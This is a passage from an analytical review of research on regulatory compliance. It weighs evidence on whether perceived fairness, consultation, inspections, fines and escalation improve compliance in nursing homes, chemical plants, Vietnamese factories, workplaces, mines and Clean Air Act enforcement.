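The result for overall fairness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about a quarter of a standard to a gain of about half a standard for each point on the fairness scale. If the true figure were at the top of that range, a home whose director rated the inspectors three points higher would have gained about one and a half more standards, as large a gain as that from praise. Fair treatment would lead to better care only through many steps, and a sample of 192 homes could easily miss the small effect that would result. Because fair inspectors tended to praise slightly more, Makkai and Braithwaite also checked whether praise was hiding an effect of fairness, but fairness still made no significant difference when they left praise out.

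Perceived fairness had a .54 correlation with satisfaction with the programme, but the homes of directors who felt fairly treated didn't improve detectably more than other homes. A regulator that judged its methods by surveying managers would have been badly misled about whether those methods improved the homes.

When Makkai and Braithwaite tested the facets separately, homes improved more if their directors felt they'd had a voice, even after allowing for praise and expected punishment. Neither the other facets nor the inspectors' courtesy made a significant difference. About 71% of directors agreed that inspectors had taken notice of what they said, and 49% thought their comments had influenced the final ratings.

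Even if none of the six facets mattered, there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one would appear to. But Makkai and Braithwaite had expected voice to be the important one after their research team watched 58 inspections, which makes a fluke less likely. Effects of some other facets would also have been harder to detect in these homes, because few directors had complaints about those facets. For example, 84% agreed that inspectors had shown no bias against them. Impartiality might matter much more where inspectors take bribes. A lack of complaints can't explain the result for consistency, though, because about 35% of directors disagreed that inspection teams were consistent.

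Fear of punishment explained compliance no better than overall fairness did. Makkai and Braithwaite had already tested the economists' expected-cost formula on nursing homes in papers of 1991 and 1994, and found that it did not generally explain compliance. In the 1996 analysis, homes whose directors expected worse punishment did not improve more than others. Both main theories therefore did badly in this industry, while habitual encouragement did well.

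### Why a correlation isn't enough

Even the finding on voice may not mean that listening to directors improves care. The directors answered the fairness questions after the second inspection, when they already had the new ratings, so a director whose home had just done well might remember the inspectors as good listeners. Alternatively, a capable director might be good both at improving a home and at getting officials to listen.

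Makkai and Braithwaite conceded another possible explanation, that assertive directors had simply argued their way to better ratings. One of their three questions partly guards against this, because it asked whether the director had influenced the ratings at the first inspection. If a director had argued the first score up, the home would have appeared to improve less afterwards, which would hide an effect of voice instead of creating one. The other two questions didn't specify an inspection, so directors may have been thinking of the second one when they answered.

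In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep raised a similar objection to research on procedural justice as a whole, most of which concerns the police. They accepted that people who think the police are fair tend to be more law-abiding, but argued that researchers had not shown that fair treatment was the cause. Someone who grew up respecting authority, for instance, may both think well of the police and obey the law. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have measured them.

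The usual solution is to assign the fairer treatment at random. If a regulator drew lots to choose which firms to consult, the chosen firms would on average be no better managed or more law-abiding than the rest, so a later difference in compliance would probably be due to the consultation. Makkai and Braithwaite themselves called for experiments. But a regulator can randomize only how it treats firms, not what managers think of that treatment. An experiment can therefore show that consultation improves compliance without showing that it does so because managers think it is fair.

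### Chemical plants that thought their regulators were fair

Glicksman and Earnhart found that, in most circumstances, American chemical plants that thought environmental enforcement was fairer complied less well with limits on pollution in their waste water. This is more or less the opposite of what the procedural justice view predicts. They surveyed plants about how fairly regulators treated them and compared the answers with the plants' compliance. Of 1,003 plants, 267 completed the survey, and the analysis covered only the larger ones, about 100 plants (39% of those that replied).

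Perceived fairness also changed how plants responded to enforcement, but in no obvious pattern. Federal inspections and informal enforcement worked better on plants that thought their regulators were fair, while state inspections and formal orders without a penalty worked worse on those plants. Neither the deterrence view nor the procedural justice view explains the difference between federal and state inspections.

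One possible explanation for the main result is that managers call a regulator fair when it leaves them alone. For suspended solids, one of the two pollutants that Glicksman and Earnhart studied, plants that had previously discharged more relative to their limits rated the regulators as fairer, possibly out of gratitude for lenient treatment. But there was no such link for organic waste, the other pollutant.

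On average, these plants discharged only about a quarter of what their permits allowed, so "complied less well" mostly meant discharging closer to the limit, not exceeding it. A manager who trusts the regulator to be reasonable about an accident might feel able to keep a smaller margin of error, so fair treatment could have increased pollution without increasing violations.

Glicksman and Earnhart tried to isolate the effect of perceived fairness by using instrumental variables, which should affect pollution only by changing managers' sense of fairness. They used past enforcement and state laws that protect firms that audit themselves. Past enforcement is a questionable choice, because a fine can lead a plant to cut its pollution whether or not the manager thinks it fair, as at the American paper mills. The instruments also predicted perceived fairness poorly, scoring about 2.4 on a test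 where researchers often look for at least 10, and Glicksman and Earnhart conceded that they might be weak. The results are a good reason not to assume that perceived fairness improves compliance, but they don't establish that it makes compliance worse.

### What managers would do in imaginary companies

In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (2018), Rorie, Simpson and colleagues asked American professionals with environmental responsibilities to read short stories about a manager's decision and rate how likely they would be to do the same. In three stories the manager broke the law by ignoring a compliance order, mislabelling hazardous waste or releasing a toxic substance into a waterway. In the other two the manager did more than the law required by keeping emissions 40% below the limit or adding security around stored chemicals.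 The professionals also rated how much they agreed with general statements, such as that regulators should give people a chance to defend their behaviour.

717 people logged in, about 12% of those who could have received the invitation, and the analysis used 1,465 of their responses to the stories. When Rorie and colleagues combined the stories about offending, none of the four statements about fairness predicted what people said they would do. The same was true of the stories about exceeding the law.

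When Rorie and colleagues analysed each story separately, they found two links. People who believed that the government should leave the blameless alone were less likely to ignore a compliance order, and people who valued voice were more likely to add security. The researchers thought these two situations differed from the rest because both involved dealing directly with a government agency, whereas a company can mislabel waste without speaking to anyone. They concluded that fairness matters to managers only when managers deal directly with regulators.

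The evidence for this idea is thin, though the idea is sensible and would fit the finding on voice in nursing homes, where directors and inspectors sat down together. Rorie and colleagues came up with the explanation after seeing the results. Four statements and five stories make 20 comparisons. One would be expected to look significant by chance, and they found two. They also advised caution about the separate analyses of offending, which had only about 200 responses each.

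A deeper problem is that the survey measured how much managers valued fairness, not how fairly they had been treated. A manager whose local inspector never listens may, for that reason, feel strongly that regulators should. The stories randomly varied details such as the company's profits and who had proposed the action, but not whether the regulator was fair, so the random variation doesn't answer Nagin and Telep's objection.

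People were more likely to go along with either kind of behaviour if a supervisor asked them to, although the effect was not significant for releasing toxins. In the story about security, a supervisor's request mattered about twice as much as a belief in voice. For ignoring a compliance order, the chance of losing the respect of people such as friends and family had more influence than any belief about fairness. An inspector who wins over a plant's environmental manager may therefore achieve little if that manager's boss wants something else.

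### A randomised trial in Vietnam

The best evidence comes from Malesky and Taussig's *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, which reports an experiment in Vietnam that randomly selected which firms had a say in a new rule. In 2014 the labour ministry was drafting a regulation to protect workers from hazardous chemicals. The law required ministries to publish drafts for comment, but they often didn't. The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry, a business association with close ties to the government, agreed to consult firms properly. Malesky and Taussig recruited 1,200 firms in and around Hanoi and divided them at random into three groups.

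A research team visited every firm and showed the chief executive or another senior manager a video of about six and a half minutes. The control group's video described the chamber's work in general. The informed group received the draft rule and a summary of 11 important clauses, and their video explained what those clauses would require. The consulted group received the same material as the informed group, and the researchers then asked them what each clause would cost, how good it was and how to improve it.

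Comparing the informed group with the control group shows the effect of knowing about the rule in advance, and comparing the consulted group with the informed group shows the effect of being asked about it. Without the informed group, nobody could have told whether consultation made firms more willing to comply or just taught them what the rule said.

About 13 months after the first visits, the chamber offered every firm a free visit from a chemical safety auditor. The auditors gave advice on meeting the new rule and scored each factory on the 10 clauses that remained in the final version. They didn't know how the experiment worked, so they had no reason to favour any group. Of the original firms, 830 took part, in almost equal proportions from each group, but many of their managers answered the survey questions and then refused to let the auditor inspect the factory.

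| | Control | Informed | Consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms at the first visit | 388 | 295 | 517 |
| Firms a year later | 265 | 205 | 360 |
| Had heard of the draft rule | 20% | 45% | 58% |
| Let the auditor inspect | 60% | 58% | 66% |
| Average share of clauses met, counting refusals as zero | 36% | 35% | 40% |
| Average share of clauses met where auditors got in | about 60% | about 60% | about 60% |

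Firms that were only informed about the draft were more than twice as likely as the control group to have heard of it, but they did not comply measurably better and were not measurably more willing to let the auditor in. Consulted firms did better on both measures.

Published figures for the gain in compliance differ slightly. Malesky and Taussig's introduction gives 42% against 36%, although the group averages in their results are 40% and 36%. J-PAL's *Participation and Regulatory Compliance Amongst Firms in Vietnam*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, gives 40.9% against 35.4% in the control group. But that 5.5-point difference is between consulted firms and informed ones, because of how Malesky and Taussig set up their model. The same model gives a gain of about 4 points over the control group.

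### The firms that refused entry

In all of these figures, a firm that refused entry is counted as meeting none of the clauses. In the factories that the auditors saw, compliance was about 60% in every group. The whole gain therefore comes from the larger number of consulted firms that let the auditors in.

Consultation may still have improved safety. It may have persuaded some firms with poor factories to let the auditor in, and their low scores may have cancelled out improvements elsewhere. The size of any gain depends heavily on how safe the factories the auditor didn't see were. The table shows what the averages would be under different assumptions.

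| Clauses met by firms that refused | Informed | Consulted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 40% | 5 |
| 30% | 48% | 50% | about 3 |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | about 0 |
| 90% | 73% | 70% | about −2 |

Malesky and Taussig did a more careful version of this test by assigning random scores to the firms that refused. The gain stayed statistically significant as long as those firms met no more than 32% of the clauses on average, about half the rate in the factories that auditors saw. The gain disappeared if they met about 60%. Under extreme assumptions in each direction, another standard method gives a range for the effect of consultation from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 7.8.

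It is unclear whether the factories that refused to admit auditors were much less safe than the others. Malesky and Taussig argue that a firm that turns away a friendly expert probably has something to hide. They point out that firms that refused were less likely to think the rule was a good one (9% against 18%) and more likely to think that officials use rules to extract bribes (50% against 43%). But these answers could explain the refusals just as well without any hidden hazards, since a manager who expects officials to demand bribes has good reason to keep a government-linked auditor out of a safe factory. Two auditors in Hanoi also had much more trouble getting in than their colleagues, which suggests that some refusals depended on the auditor, although leaving those two out made little difference to the overall results.

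The best sign of a real improvement comes from districts where more than 80% of firms let the auditor in, so assumptions about refusals matter much less. Consulted firms there scored about 6 points higher than informed ones, about the same as in the full sample. But with only 207 firms, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial is more convincing on access itself. Letting an auditor in is an action rather than an opinion, and measuring it requires no assumption about conditions inside the firms that refused. Consulted firms were 8 percentage points more likely than informed ones to allow an inspection, and 6 points more likely than the control group. The result looks very secure in Malesky and Taussig's main analysis, but less so in a simple comparison of averages. In that comparison, chance alone would produce a gap that large from the informed group about 6% of the time,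 and from the control group about 12% of the time. Malesky and Taussig also did not list access as an outcome in the plan they registered before the trial.

Accepting a free advisory visit is voluntary, so it doesn't count as compliance. It still helps a regulator that can't find every hazard itself, especially where inspectors are scarce and firms distrust them.

### Why consultation might have worked

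The trial assigned firms at random, so Nagin and Telep's objection largely doesn't apply, at least for access. The consulted firms weren't better managed or friendlier to the government to begin with. But the trial can't show that they acted differently because they thought the process was fair, since nobody asked them whether it was.

The closest measure of perceived fairness came from asking firms whether officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them. Agreement rose by 24 points among consulted firms and by 17 points among the others. Malesky and Taussig treat this as a measure of legitimacy, though the question is about competence, and they caution that a single survey answer can be interpreted in other ways.

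Malesky and Taussig did largely rule out the possibility that firms complied because their comments had made the rule easier to follow. Only 28% of consulted firms made comments substantial enough to affect the text. When they excluded these firms, along with similar ones from the other groups, the apparent benefit of consultation grew, which suggests that being consulted mattered more than changing the rule.

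Consultation may instead have worked by teaching firms more about the rules, and this explanation is harder to rule out. A manager who has to work out the cost of a washing basin outside the chemical store will probably remember the clause, and may also suspect that someone will come to check. A year later, consulted firms were more likely than informed ones to have heard of the draft. Malesky and Taussig tried to test this explanation by sending 97 of the informed firms a report on changes to the draft, which every consulted firm also received. The report made no noticeable difference, but the test was limited because reading a posted report is a poor substitute for being interviewed.

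Consultation may also achieve less elsewhere. Many of these firms were small, and their owners often worked on site, so an explosion could have killed the owner as well as the staff. A company that pollutes a river downstream has less of its own at stake. Firms' comments directly changed only three clauses. If firms learn over several rounds that officials seldom act on what they say, the goodwill may not last and could turn into the backlash that Lind and Arndt warn of.

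### Hearing that other firms had a say

Visiting every firm before making every rule would be far too expensive, so Malesky and Taussig (2019), in *How Do Firms Feel About Participation by Their Peers*, tested whether firms respond to hearing that similar firms had taken part. They invited 488 firms in Ho Chi Minh City, almost 1,500 km from Hanoi, to compare old and new versions of 14 clauses from the same chemicals rule. Managers of 121 firms replied. Some, chosen at random, read that the changes came from safety experts, and others read that the changes came from more than 400 small and medium-sized businesses.

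Managers who heard that businesses had advised on the changes viewed the government more favorably. Only 6% of them (4 of 68) agreed that officials use rules to extract informal payments, compared with about 25% (13 of 53) of those who heard about experts. Many managers had answered "don't know", and Malesky and Taussig estimated their answers, but the difference was similar among the 72 who gave an opinion. Hearing about the businesses' role did not change what managers thought of the clauses themselves.

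The survey didn't measure compliance, so it doesn't show whether a better opinion of officials would have made any factory safer. The trial in the north gives some reason to doubt that it would. The control group in that trial also watched a video about the chamber's efforts to consult businesses. Their opinion of officials improved a good deal over the following year, but they complied no better than the informed firms.

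The follow-up is also relevant to the criticism that partnership serves the regulated firms. Managers preferred the new wording more often in the eight clauses that Malesky and Taussig credited to business input (60%) than in the six that only experts had influenced (39%), even though the survey didn't label the clauses by source. Critics might suspect that businesses had simply weakened the rule, and independent chemical safety experts judged that three of the eight business-influenced changes did make workers less safe. One of the three cut the minimum distance between welding and stored chemicals from 20 metres to 15.

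But that change seems to have come from the drafting committee. According to the account of the original trial, a firm had asked for a shorter distance only where a wall stood in between, and the committee shortened it everywhere. The three changes that came directly from firms' comments were all neutral or made workers safer. For example, one let factories mix solvents behind a protective shield instead of keeping the work 10 metres from any flame. This is a small sample from one rule, but consultation doesn't appear to have led to regulatory capture in this case.

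### Unequal fines that firms can see

Fairness between firms can matter as well as fairness to each firm. In *The effect of transparent unequal penalty rates on safety compliance*, Kogler, Olsen and colleagues (2023) recruited 666 people in Britain for an online experiment in which each played the owner of a small or large toy company. In each of 18 rounds, players received an income and decided how much of it to spend on required safety measures. They kept part of what they earned, so they could make more money by not complying.

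A player who skimped on safety and happened to be audited paid a fine. In some versions, both large and small businesses paid half of what they had saved. In others, large businesses paid one and a half times what they had saved, while small ones paid half. Half of the players learned only their own rate, and the rest also saw the rate for the other size of business.

In an experiment by Kogler and colleagues, higher fines deterred players who owned large businesses less when they could see that small businesses paid a lower rate. Players were assigned to the different versions at random, so the information must have made the difference, not some prior attitude to authority. The fine and the chance of an audit were the same whether or not players knew what others paid, so a theory in which firms respond only to their own expected costs can't easily explain the result.

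It can't easily explain why some players obeyed the rules either. The chance of an audit was never above 20%, so even at the higher fine rate, the average fine was at most 30% of the money saved by not spending on safety. Someone who cared only about average earnings would never have spent anything on safety.

The players were volunteers who earned about £6 each, and most had probably never run a company. Chief executives, who have far more money at stake, as well as lawyers and shareholders, may respond differently. But competing companies do learn about each other's penalties, and the experiment suggests that publishing them could weaken a policy of fining large firms more heavily. A regulator could try to prevent this by explaining that a fine large enough to ruin a family business may be too small for a multinational to notice. Large companies might accept a higher rate more readily if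 they heard that reason first.

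## Cooperation and sanctions compared in mines, workplaces and pollution control

Regulators can choose whether their inspectors advise firms or punish them, even though they can't choose what managers think of them. This section compares whether firms comply more when they get help and dialogue or when they get fines. In workplaces, inspections that end in an order or a large penalty seem to do more good than those that end in neither, and adding advice to an inspection seems to help further. Studies of polluting plants disagree, partly because some measured pollution and others measured how carefully plants check themselves. Nearly all of this research is limited because regulators don't choose at random which firms to punish.

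### Why raw comparisons mislead

Suppose an inspector visits 200 factories. Half are careful and have 2 injuries a year each, and half are careless and have 8. The inspector usually advises managers who seem cooperative and fines those who don't, so most of the careful factories get advice and most of the careless ones get fines. Suppose also that neither the advice nor the fines change anything.

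| | Careful factories | Careless factories | Average injuries per factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised | 80 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Fined | 20 | 80 | 6.8 |

The advised factories have fewer than half as many injuries as the fined ones, although the advice had no effect. Statisticians call this selection bias. Regulators treat cooperative firms cooperatively, so the treatment appears to produce results that are due to the kind of firm that receives it.

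Comparing each factory with its own past removes lasting differences between careful and careless firms, but it can exaggerate the effect of punishment. Inspectors often visit after a bad year. A factory that normally has 3 injuries a year might have 9 through bad luck, pay a fine, and return to 3 the next year, so the fine would seem to have prevented 6 injuries. Selection can therefore make either punishment or cooperation look more effective than it is, depending on how the agency picks its targets.

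Advice is harder to evaluate where firms have to ask for it, because a manager who invites an adviser into the factory has already decided to put some effort into safety. Inspectors also react to things that no database records, such as a manager's tone of voice.

### Inspections, orders and fines in workplaces

Random selection removes the problem, at least for inspections themselves. California's workplace-safety regulator chose some workplaces to inspect at random, and Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees. The researchers found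 no sign that inspections hurt sales, employment or credit ratings.

Inspectors visited randomly selected workplaces but cited the violations they found, so the firms they fined were presumably in worse condition than those they didn't fine. Comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces gives good evidence that inspections reduce injuries, but it can't separate the effect of a fine from the effect of the inspector's advice, or of an outsider walking round and pointing out problems.

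*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled the results of studies from Europe and North America. In the table, a relative risk of 0.75 means the risk was a quarter lower in inspected workplaces than in uninspected ones. A range that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Outcome | Studies | Relative risk | 95% confidence range |
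|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries, all studies | 12 | 0.75 | 0.57–0.97 |
| Injuries, studies from an earlier review | 10 | 0.72 | 0.52–1.00 |
| Injuries, newer studies | 2 | 0.89 | 0.83–0.96 |
| Breaking safety rules, all studies | 5 | 0.68 | 0.45–1.01 |
| Breaking safety rules, studies from an earlier review | 4 | 0.62 | 0.39–1.00 |

More than 99% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the fall a regulator sees may differ from the average of a quarter. Most of the studies were observational, and Schubert and colleagues did not grade them for bias. The two newer studies found an 11% fall in injuries, close to the 9% that Levine and colleagues found when workplaces were randomly selected for inspection. Some of the larger estimates in older studies may therefore be partly due to inspectors arriving after a bad year, when injuries might have fallen anyway.

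The pooled studies also cover different styles of enforcement. Three of the twelve injury studies looked specifically at inspections that led to a penalty, and one of the five compliance studies looked at "supportive" inspections in Canada. The only injury study of mines covered American coal mines in 1973–75.

What happens after an inspector finds a problem is more relevant here. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) screened almost 12,000 references for *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* and kept 43 studies. According to EHS Today's *Study* (2016), they concluded that inspections ending in a citation or penalty lead employers to reduce injuries. The president of the institute that ran the review added that such inspections were much more effective than the possibility of inspection alone.

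The review is better evidence against inspections that lead to no action than against a cooperative style, because it defines "penalty" broadly. According to the magazine OHS Canada, Tompa and colleagues counted an order to fix a hazard as a penalty, and found that orders worked without any fine. Firms must obey an order, unlike advice, but a firm that complies pays only for the repair, and many supporters of cooperation would be content for an inspector to issue one.

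The American paper mills showed almost the reverse pattern. Formal orders had no detectable effect, and a fine influenced other mills in the state nearly as much as the mill that paid it. Perhaps the managers of a few large mills under one state agency closely follow enforcement against each other, while the owner of a small workshop never hears about a fine against a nearby firm. If so, an agency that oversees thousands of small employers would have to rely more on visiting them.

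Reviewers have also disagreed about how well fines work. A 2013 review, *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, called their effect uncertain and rated the evidence as low or very low quality. Schubert and colleagues cite later work in which high penalties, but not low ones, made enforcement more effective. They also warn against generalising, because some agencies may need orders and fines only for firms that ignored a letter sent after an inspection. If so, the fined firms are the ones most resistant to complying, and a raw comparison with other firms will make fines look less effective than they are.

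Some evidence also supports giving advice. In two studies reviewed by Schubert and colleagues, managers who had a consultation after an inspection put more safety measures in place than managers who had only the inspection. An American study linked inspections combined with consultation visits to fewer deaths than inspections alone, while the average size of penalties made no apparent difference. Another study found that inspectors got better results if they could explain what had to change.

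In all of these cases, the advice came with an inspection, so they support adding help to enforcement but provide little evidence on whether help could replace it.

The review also found that after inspections, repeat violations became less common in companies with at least 250 employees but more common in those with up to 20. Larger companies tend to employ safety specialists, who can fix the problems an inspector lists. A small firm may not know how, so a follow-up visit from an adviser could help it more than another fine. In addition, companies that had broken the rules in one American state later committed fewer violations there and more in other states. A regulator that looks only at its own territory may therefore take credit for solving a problem that the company has moved elsewhere.

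### Mines before and after Gretley

Selection is less of a problem when a regulator changes its style towards a whole industry at once, because inspectors are no longer sorting friendly firms from hostile ones. In *Regulation and the Role of Trust*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) studied the result of such a change in the mines of New South Wales.

In 1996, miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into old workings full of water, and four of them drowned. The companies that ran the mine had relied on plans from a government agency that were badly wrong. A judge still convicted the companies, two managers and a surveyor, ruling that the companies should have checked the plans themselves. The surveyor won on appeal, but the other convictions stood.

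Before the Gretley disaster, the state's inspectors had advised and persuaded. In the seven years leading up to it, 33 people died in the state's coal mines and nobody was prosecuted. At an asbestos mine in Baryulgil, inspectors routinely told the managers when they were coming, which gave them time to hide the worst breaches. After Gretley, under pressure from the miners' union, the government set up an investigation unit staffed mostly by former police officers. Between 1999 and August 2008, the state won 33 prosecutions.

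Gunningham and Sinclair drew on 151 interviews at 13 mines and spoke to company executives, inspectors and union officials. They found no sign that managers had ever distrusted the old inspectorate. Relations at Baryulgil were cordial, yet people died there from diseases caused by asbestos.

Under the new approach, almost every manager interviewed felt a sense of injustice. Their main grievance was that the state prosecuted people who had neither meant harm nor been reckless. Companies also accused the department of going back on its word, for example by appearing to agree to a type of diesel equipment and then refusing to approve it. Some inspectors, in turn, thought that companies cut staff to save money and then relied on internal audits that rated dangerous mines as safe.

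The clearest change was that people shared less information with each other. Managers who had once handed over documents voluntarily now consulted lawyers from the start of an accident investigation. One inspector estimated that managers refused to talk without a lawyer present 10–20% of the time. A mining company complained that lessons from fatal accidents took more than two years to reach other mines, because nobody involved would discuss the causes until the court case was over. Many inspectors also stopped giving advice, since a company could use it as a defence if it later ended up in court.

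These accounts fit the argument that firms volunteer information only to a regulator they trust. However, Gunningham and Sinclair admit that there is "no credible statistical evidence" on whether the mines became more dangerous. Deaths are too few in any one year to reveal a trend, and the state began its database of incidents only after Gretley. Better records might not have settled the question, because frightened managers may report fewer of their accidents.

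The interviews also have limits. Managers who fear prosecution have an incentive to say that it is bad for safety, and the Australian coal industry's research programme helped to pay for the study. Most of the inspectors agreed about the harm, which is stronger evidence. However, inspectors also said that they had become more willing to stop production at a dangerous mine, and one called this "a fairly regular event". At Pike River, inspectors only negotiated and never stopped production. If stopping work prevented even one disaster, the tougher approach may have saved more lives than were lost through the decline in trust, but interviews could not show this.

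Gunningham and Sinclair concluded that persuasion is counterproductive when it slides into capture, and that prosecution can be "equally counterproductive". "Equally" overstates their evidence, which concerns relationships and the flow of information rather than injuries. But they make a good case that the choice of whom to prosecute affects how managers respond. Gunningham proposes that the state should choose cases by risk, past record and blame, rather than by whether somebody died. A company that ignored repeated warnings about a flooded tunnel would then be prosecuted even if every miner got out, while a careful company that suffered a freak accident would not. He thinks a handful of well-chosen cases a year would be enough to keep the threat credible.

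This would also answer some objections to partnership, because it would take companies to court over serious dangers before anyone was hurt. Families of the dead might still struggle to accept that a fatal accident led to no prosecution, and a court may be the only place where the company has to explain itself in public.

### Chemical plants on good terms with their regulators

Interviews can show how trust breaks down but can't measure the size of its effect. Earnhart and Glicksman (2015), in *Coercive vs. cooperative enforcement*, tried to measure the effect of cooperation using the same survey of American chemical plants as their study of perceived fairness. They scored each plant's relationship with its water regulator from 0 (fully coercive) to 7 (fully cooperative), with one point for each of the answers below.

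| Answer that earned a point | Share of plants |
|---|---|
| The relationship is generally cooperative | 97% |
| The regulator's treatment is always fair | 81% |
| The plant usually deals with the same official | 58% |
| It has not taken a disagreement to the official's supervisor | 79% |
| It has not asked an elected official for help | 95% |
| It usually deals with the state, not the federal agency | 99% |
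| It would always be likely to admit inspectors who arrive unannounced | 90% |

They then looked at how often each plant audited its own compliance with its waste water limits. Among the 215 plants with complete answers, each extra point was associated with about a quarter more audits. The result held when they controlled for a plant's size, age and ownership, and for recent inspections and enforcement. They took it as support for a more cooperative approach.

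The plants give little information about coercion, though, because hardly any of them experienced it. Only 2% scored 3 or less, and almost three-quarters scored 6 or 7, so Earnhart and Glicksman were mostly comparing plants that got on very well with their regulators to plants that got on fairly well. The results are weak evidence that a regulator could drop its fines and expect more audits, since these friendly relationships all existed in a system with fines.

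Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a plant that audits itself every week gives its regulator little reason for conflict. Earnhart and Glicksman tested for this and found no sign of it, but such tests can fail to detect it. Both measures also came from the plants' own answers.

The choice of outcome matters even more. Audits are a way to find violations, and earlier research linked frequent audits to better compliance, but river pollution depends on what plants discharge. In the same survey, plants that thought enforcement was fairer mostly complied less well with their discharge limits. Good relations could therefore appear to work if a regulator judged them by audits, but not if it judged them by discharges.

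In a separate analysis of audit frequency, Earnhart and Glicksman (2015) found that plants with a more stable and higher-quality relationship audited themselves more often, while plants that described the relationship as completely fair audited less often. The fairness item may therefore not belong with the others, since cooperation and perceived fairness seem to be different things, at least in this industry. A plant manager might audit more because an official who knows the site and answers the telephone is useful. A manager who is sure of fair treatment may see less need to look for problems before an inspector does.

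Federal inspections were associated with fewer audits the following year. Earnhart and Glicksman suggest this may be because federal inspectors are more heavy-handed than state ones. But there was only about one federal inspection a year for every 24 plants, so a few unusual sites could have produced the result. Fines and other enforcement actions had no consistent link with audits.

### Tougher and gentler governments

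In comparisons of whole governments, coercion has mostly worked better than cooperation. Earnhart and Glicksman cite Kathryn Harrison's 1995 study of pulp and paper mills, which found much lower compliance with water-pollution rules in Canada, where officials mainly cooperated with mills, than in the United States. Raymond Burby compared American states' programmes to stop soil washing off urban land and found that the best performers tended to be highly coercive.

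Comparing countries doesn't remove selection effects, because a country that funds tough enforcement may also have clearer rules, newer mills or voters who care more about rivers. Still, these results count against the view that coercion generally backfires, since resentment should have made compliance worse in the tougher places. William Andreen looked at change over time instead, and found that compliance among large American dischargers stayed about the same while many states replaced part of their traditional enforcement with cooperation.

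The type of rule may explain some of the disagreement. Burby and Robert Paterson found that cooperation improved compliance much more with performance standards than with specification standards. A performance standard sets a result, such as how much mud may leave a building site, and lets the builder choose how to achieve it, while a specification standard requires particular equipment, such as a fence of a certain height. An official's advice is more useful to a builder who has to find a solution than to one who has been told what to install.

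Halfway measures may be worse than either cooperation or strong sanctions. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of waste water from chemical plants between 1995 and 2001, found that where enforcement was weak, making punishment more likely or more severe could increase pollution. Where enforcement was already strong, both changes reduced pollution, and raising the likelihood of punishment worked better than raising its severity. This resembles the finding that only high penalties improve workplace safety. One possible reason is that a small fine annoys managers but is too small to matter to the company's finances.

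A regulator can't assume that being friendly beforehand will make punishment work better. Raff and Earnhart (2018), in *Effect of Cooperative Enforcement Strategies on Wastewater Management*, found that the more severe forms of enforcement did less to improve companies' environmental management when the regulator's general approach was cooperative. Responsive regulation predicts something closer to the opposite, since a sanction is supposed to carry more weight after dialogue has failed. Companies on good terms with officials may assume that they can negotiate a sanction away, or they may see it as a betrayal. They may also already be so well run that a fine has nothing left to improve. If companies expect to bargain, the regulator needs to follow through more reliably, whereas if they feel betrayed, it needs to warn them earlier.

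### What escalation adds under the Clean Air Act

A regulator can use advice and punishment on different firms, or on the same firm at different times. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) goes fairly easy on most air polluters at first, but those it lists as high priority violators face more inspections, larger fines and deadlines for repairs. Blundell and colleagues describe an oil refinery in Texas that had only minor violations until 2011, when a closed valve caused a leak that included benzene and the refinery became a high priority violator. In 2012 it had another small release, much like its earlier ones, but the fine was twice as large. The pressure continued until the refinery had made two investments in controlling and monitoring its pollution. By 2013 it was back to ordinary treatment.

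To find out how much this escalation achieves, Blundell and colleagues used records of inspections, violations, fines and investments for nearly every plant in seven polluting industries over seven years. They estimated what scrutiny and investment cost plants by looking at when plants chose to invest. If a plant spends heavily to get off the priority list, for example, being on the list must be costly. They used these estimates to simulate how plants would behave under different policies.

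| Policy | Change in pollution damage | Change in total fines |
|---|---|---|
| No escalation, with total fines held constant | +164% | none |
| No escalation, with pollution damage held constant | none | +519% |
| Double fines for high priority violators | −3.3% | +13% |
| Fines in proportion to harm, scaled to hold pollution damage constant | none | +394% |

Without escalation, the EPA would have to collect about six times as much in fines to keep the air as clean. Escalation requires less in fines because plants' compliance costs differ and the agency can't tailor its penalties to them. Many plants will fix a first violation to avoid harsher treatment later, so the agency can save large fines for those that don't. Harrington's model, in which firms comply to get off a list of closely watched firms, uses the same incentive.

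The third row shows that doubling the fines for the worst category would reduce pollution damage very little, which is a reason not to rely simply on harsher penalties at the top of the pyramid. The gap between the agency's treatment of plants with good records and those with bad ones was apparently already large enough to motivate most of the plants that any fine could.

Fines in proportion to harm (the last row) appear fair because two plants that do the same damage pay the same amount. But polluters would pay almost five times as much in total, and the air would be no cleaner. A regulator that wants to treat equal harm equally may therefore have to collect far more money or accept more pollution. The EPA tries to reconcile these aims by telling officials to take a plant's history into account but to treat similar violators alike.

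Separate evidence suggests that the agency's attention has its own effect. The EPA used to keep a monthly watch list of high priority violators that had been slow to resolve their violations, and in late 2011 the public learned which plants were on some of the lists. Using the changes that followed, *The Clean Air Act Watch List* (Evans, 2016) estimates that being listed for the first time cut a plant's chance of being in violation by 10 to 15 percentage points. The list was used to track plants, not to fine them, but a listed plant could reasonably expect more trouble if it did nothing.

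Neither study supports the idea that plants improve because their managers feel fairly treated. The simulated plants respond only to costs, so the gains come from the tit-for-tat version of responsive regulation, not from its appeal to a manager's conscience. The EPA is gentler with ordinary violators only in that it inspects and fines them less.

The estimates also depend on strong assumptions. Blundell and colleagues lacked detailed pollution data for most plants, so they inferred investments from the regulator's records, which generally leave out small improvements. They also assumed that plants correctly foresee how the agency will respond to each violation. A manager who has never heard of the priority list, or who doubts that officials will use it, would have no reason to act before the plant is put on it.

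## Do regulators escalate as planned, and do firms notice?

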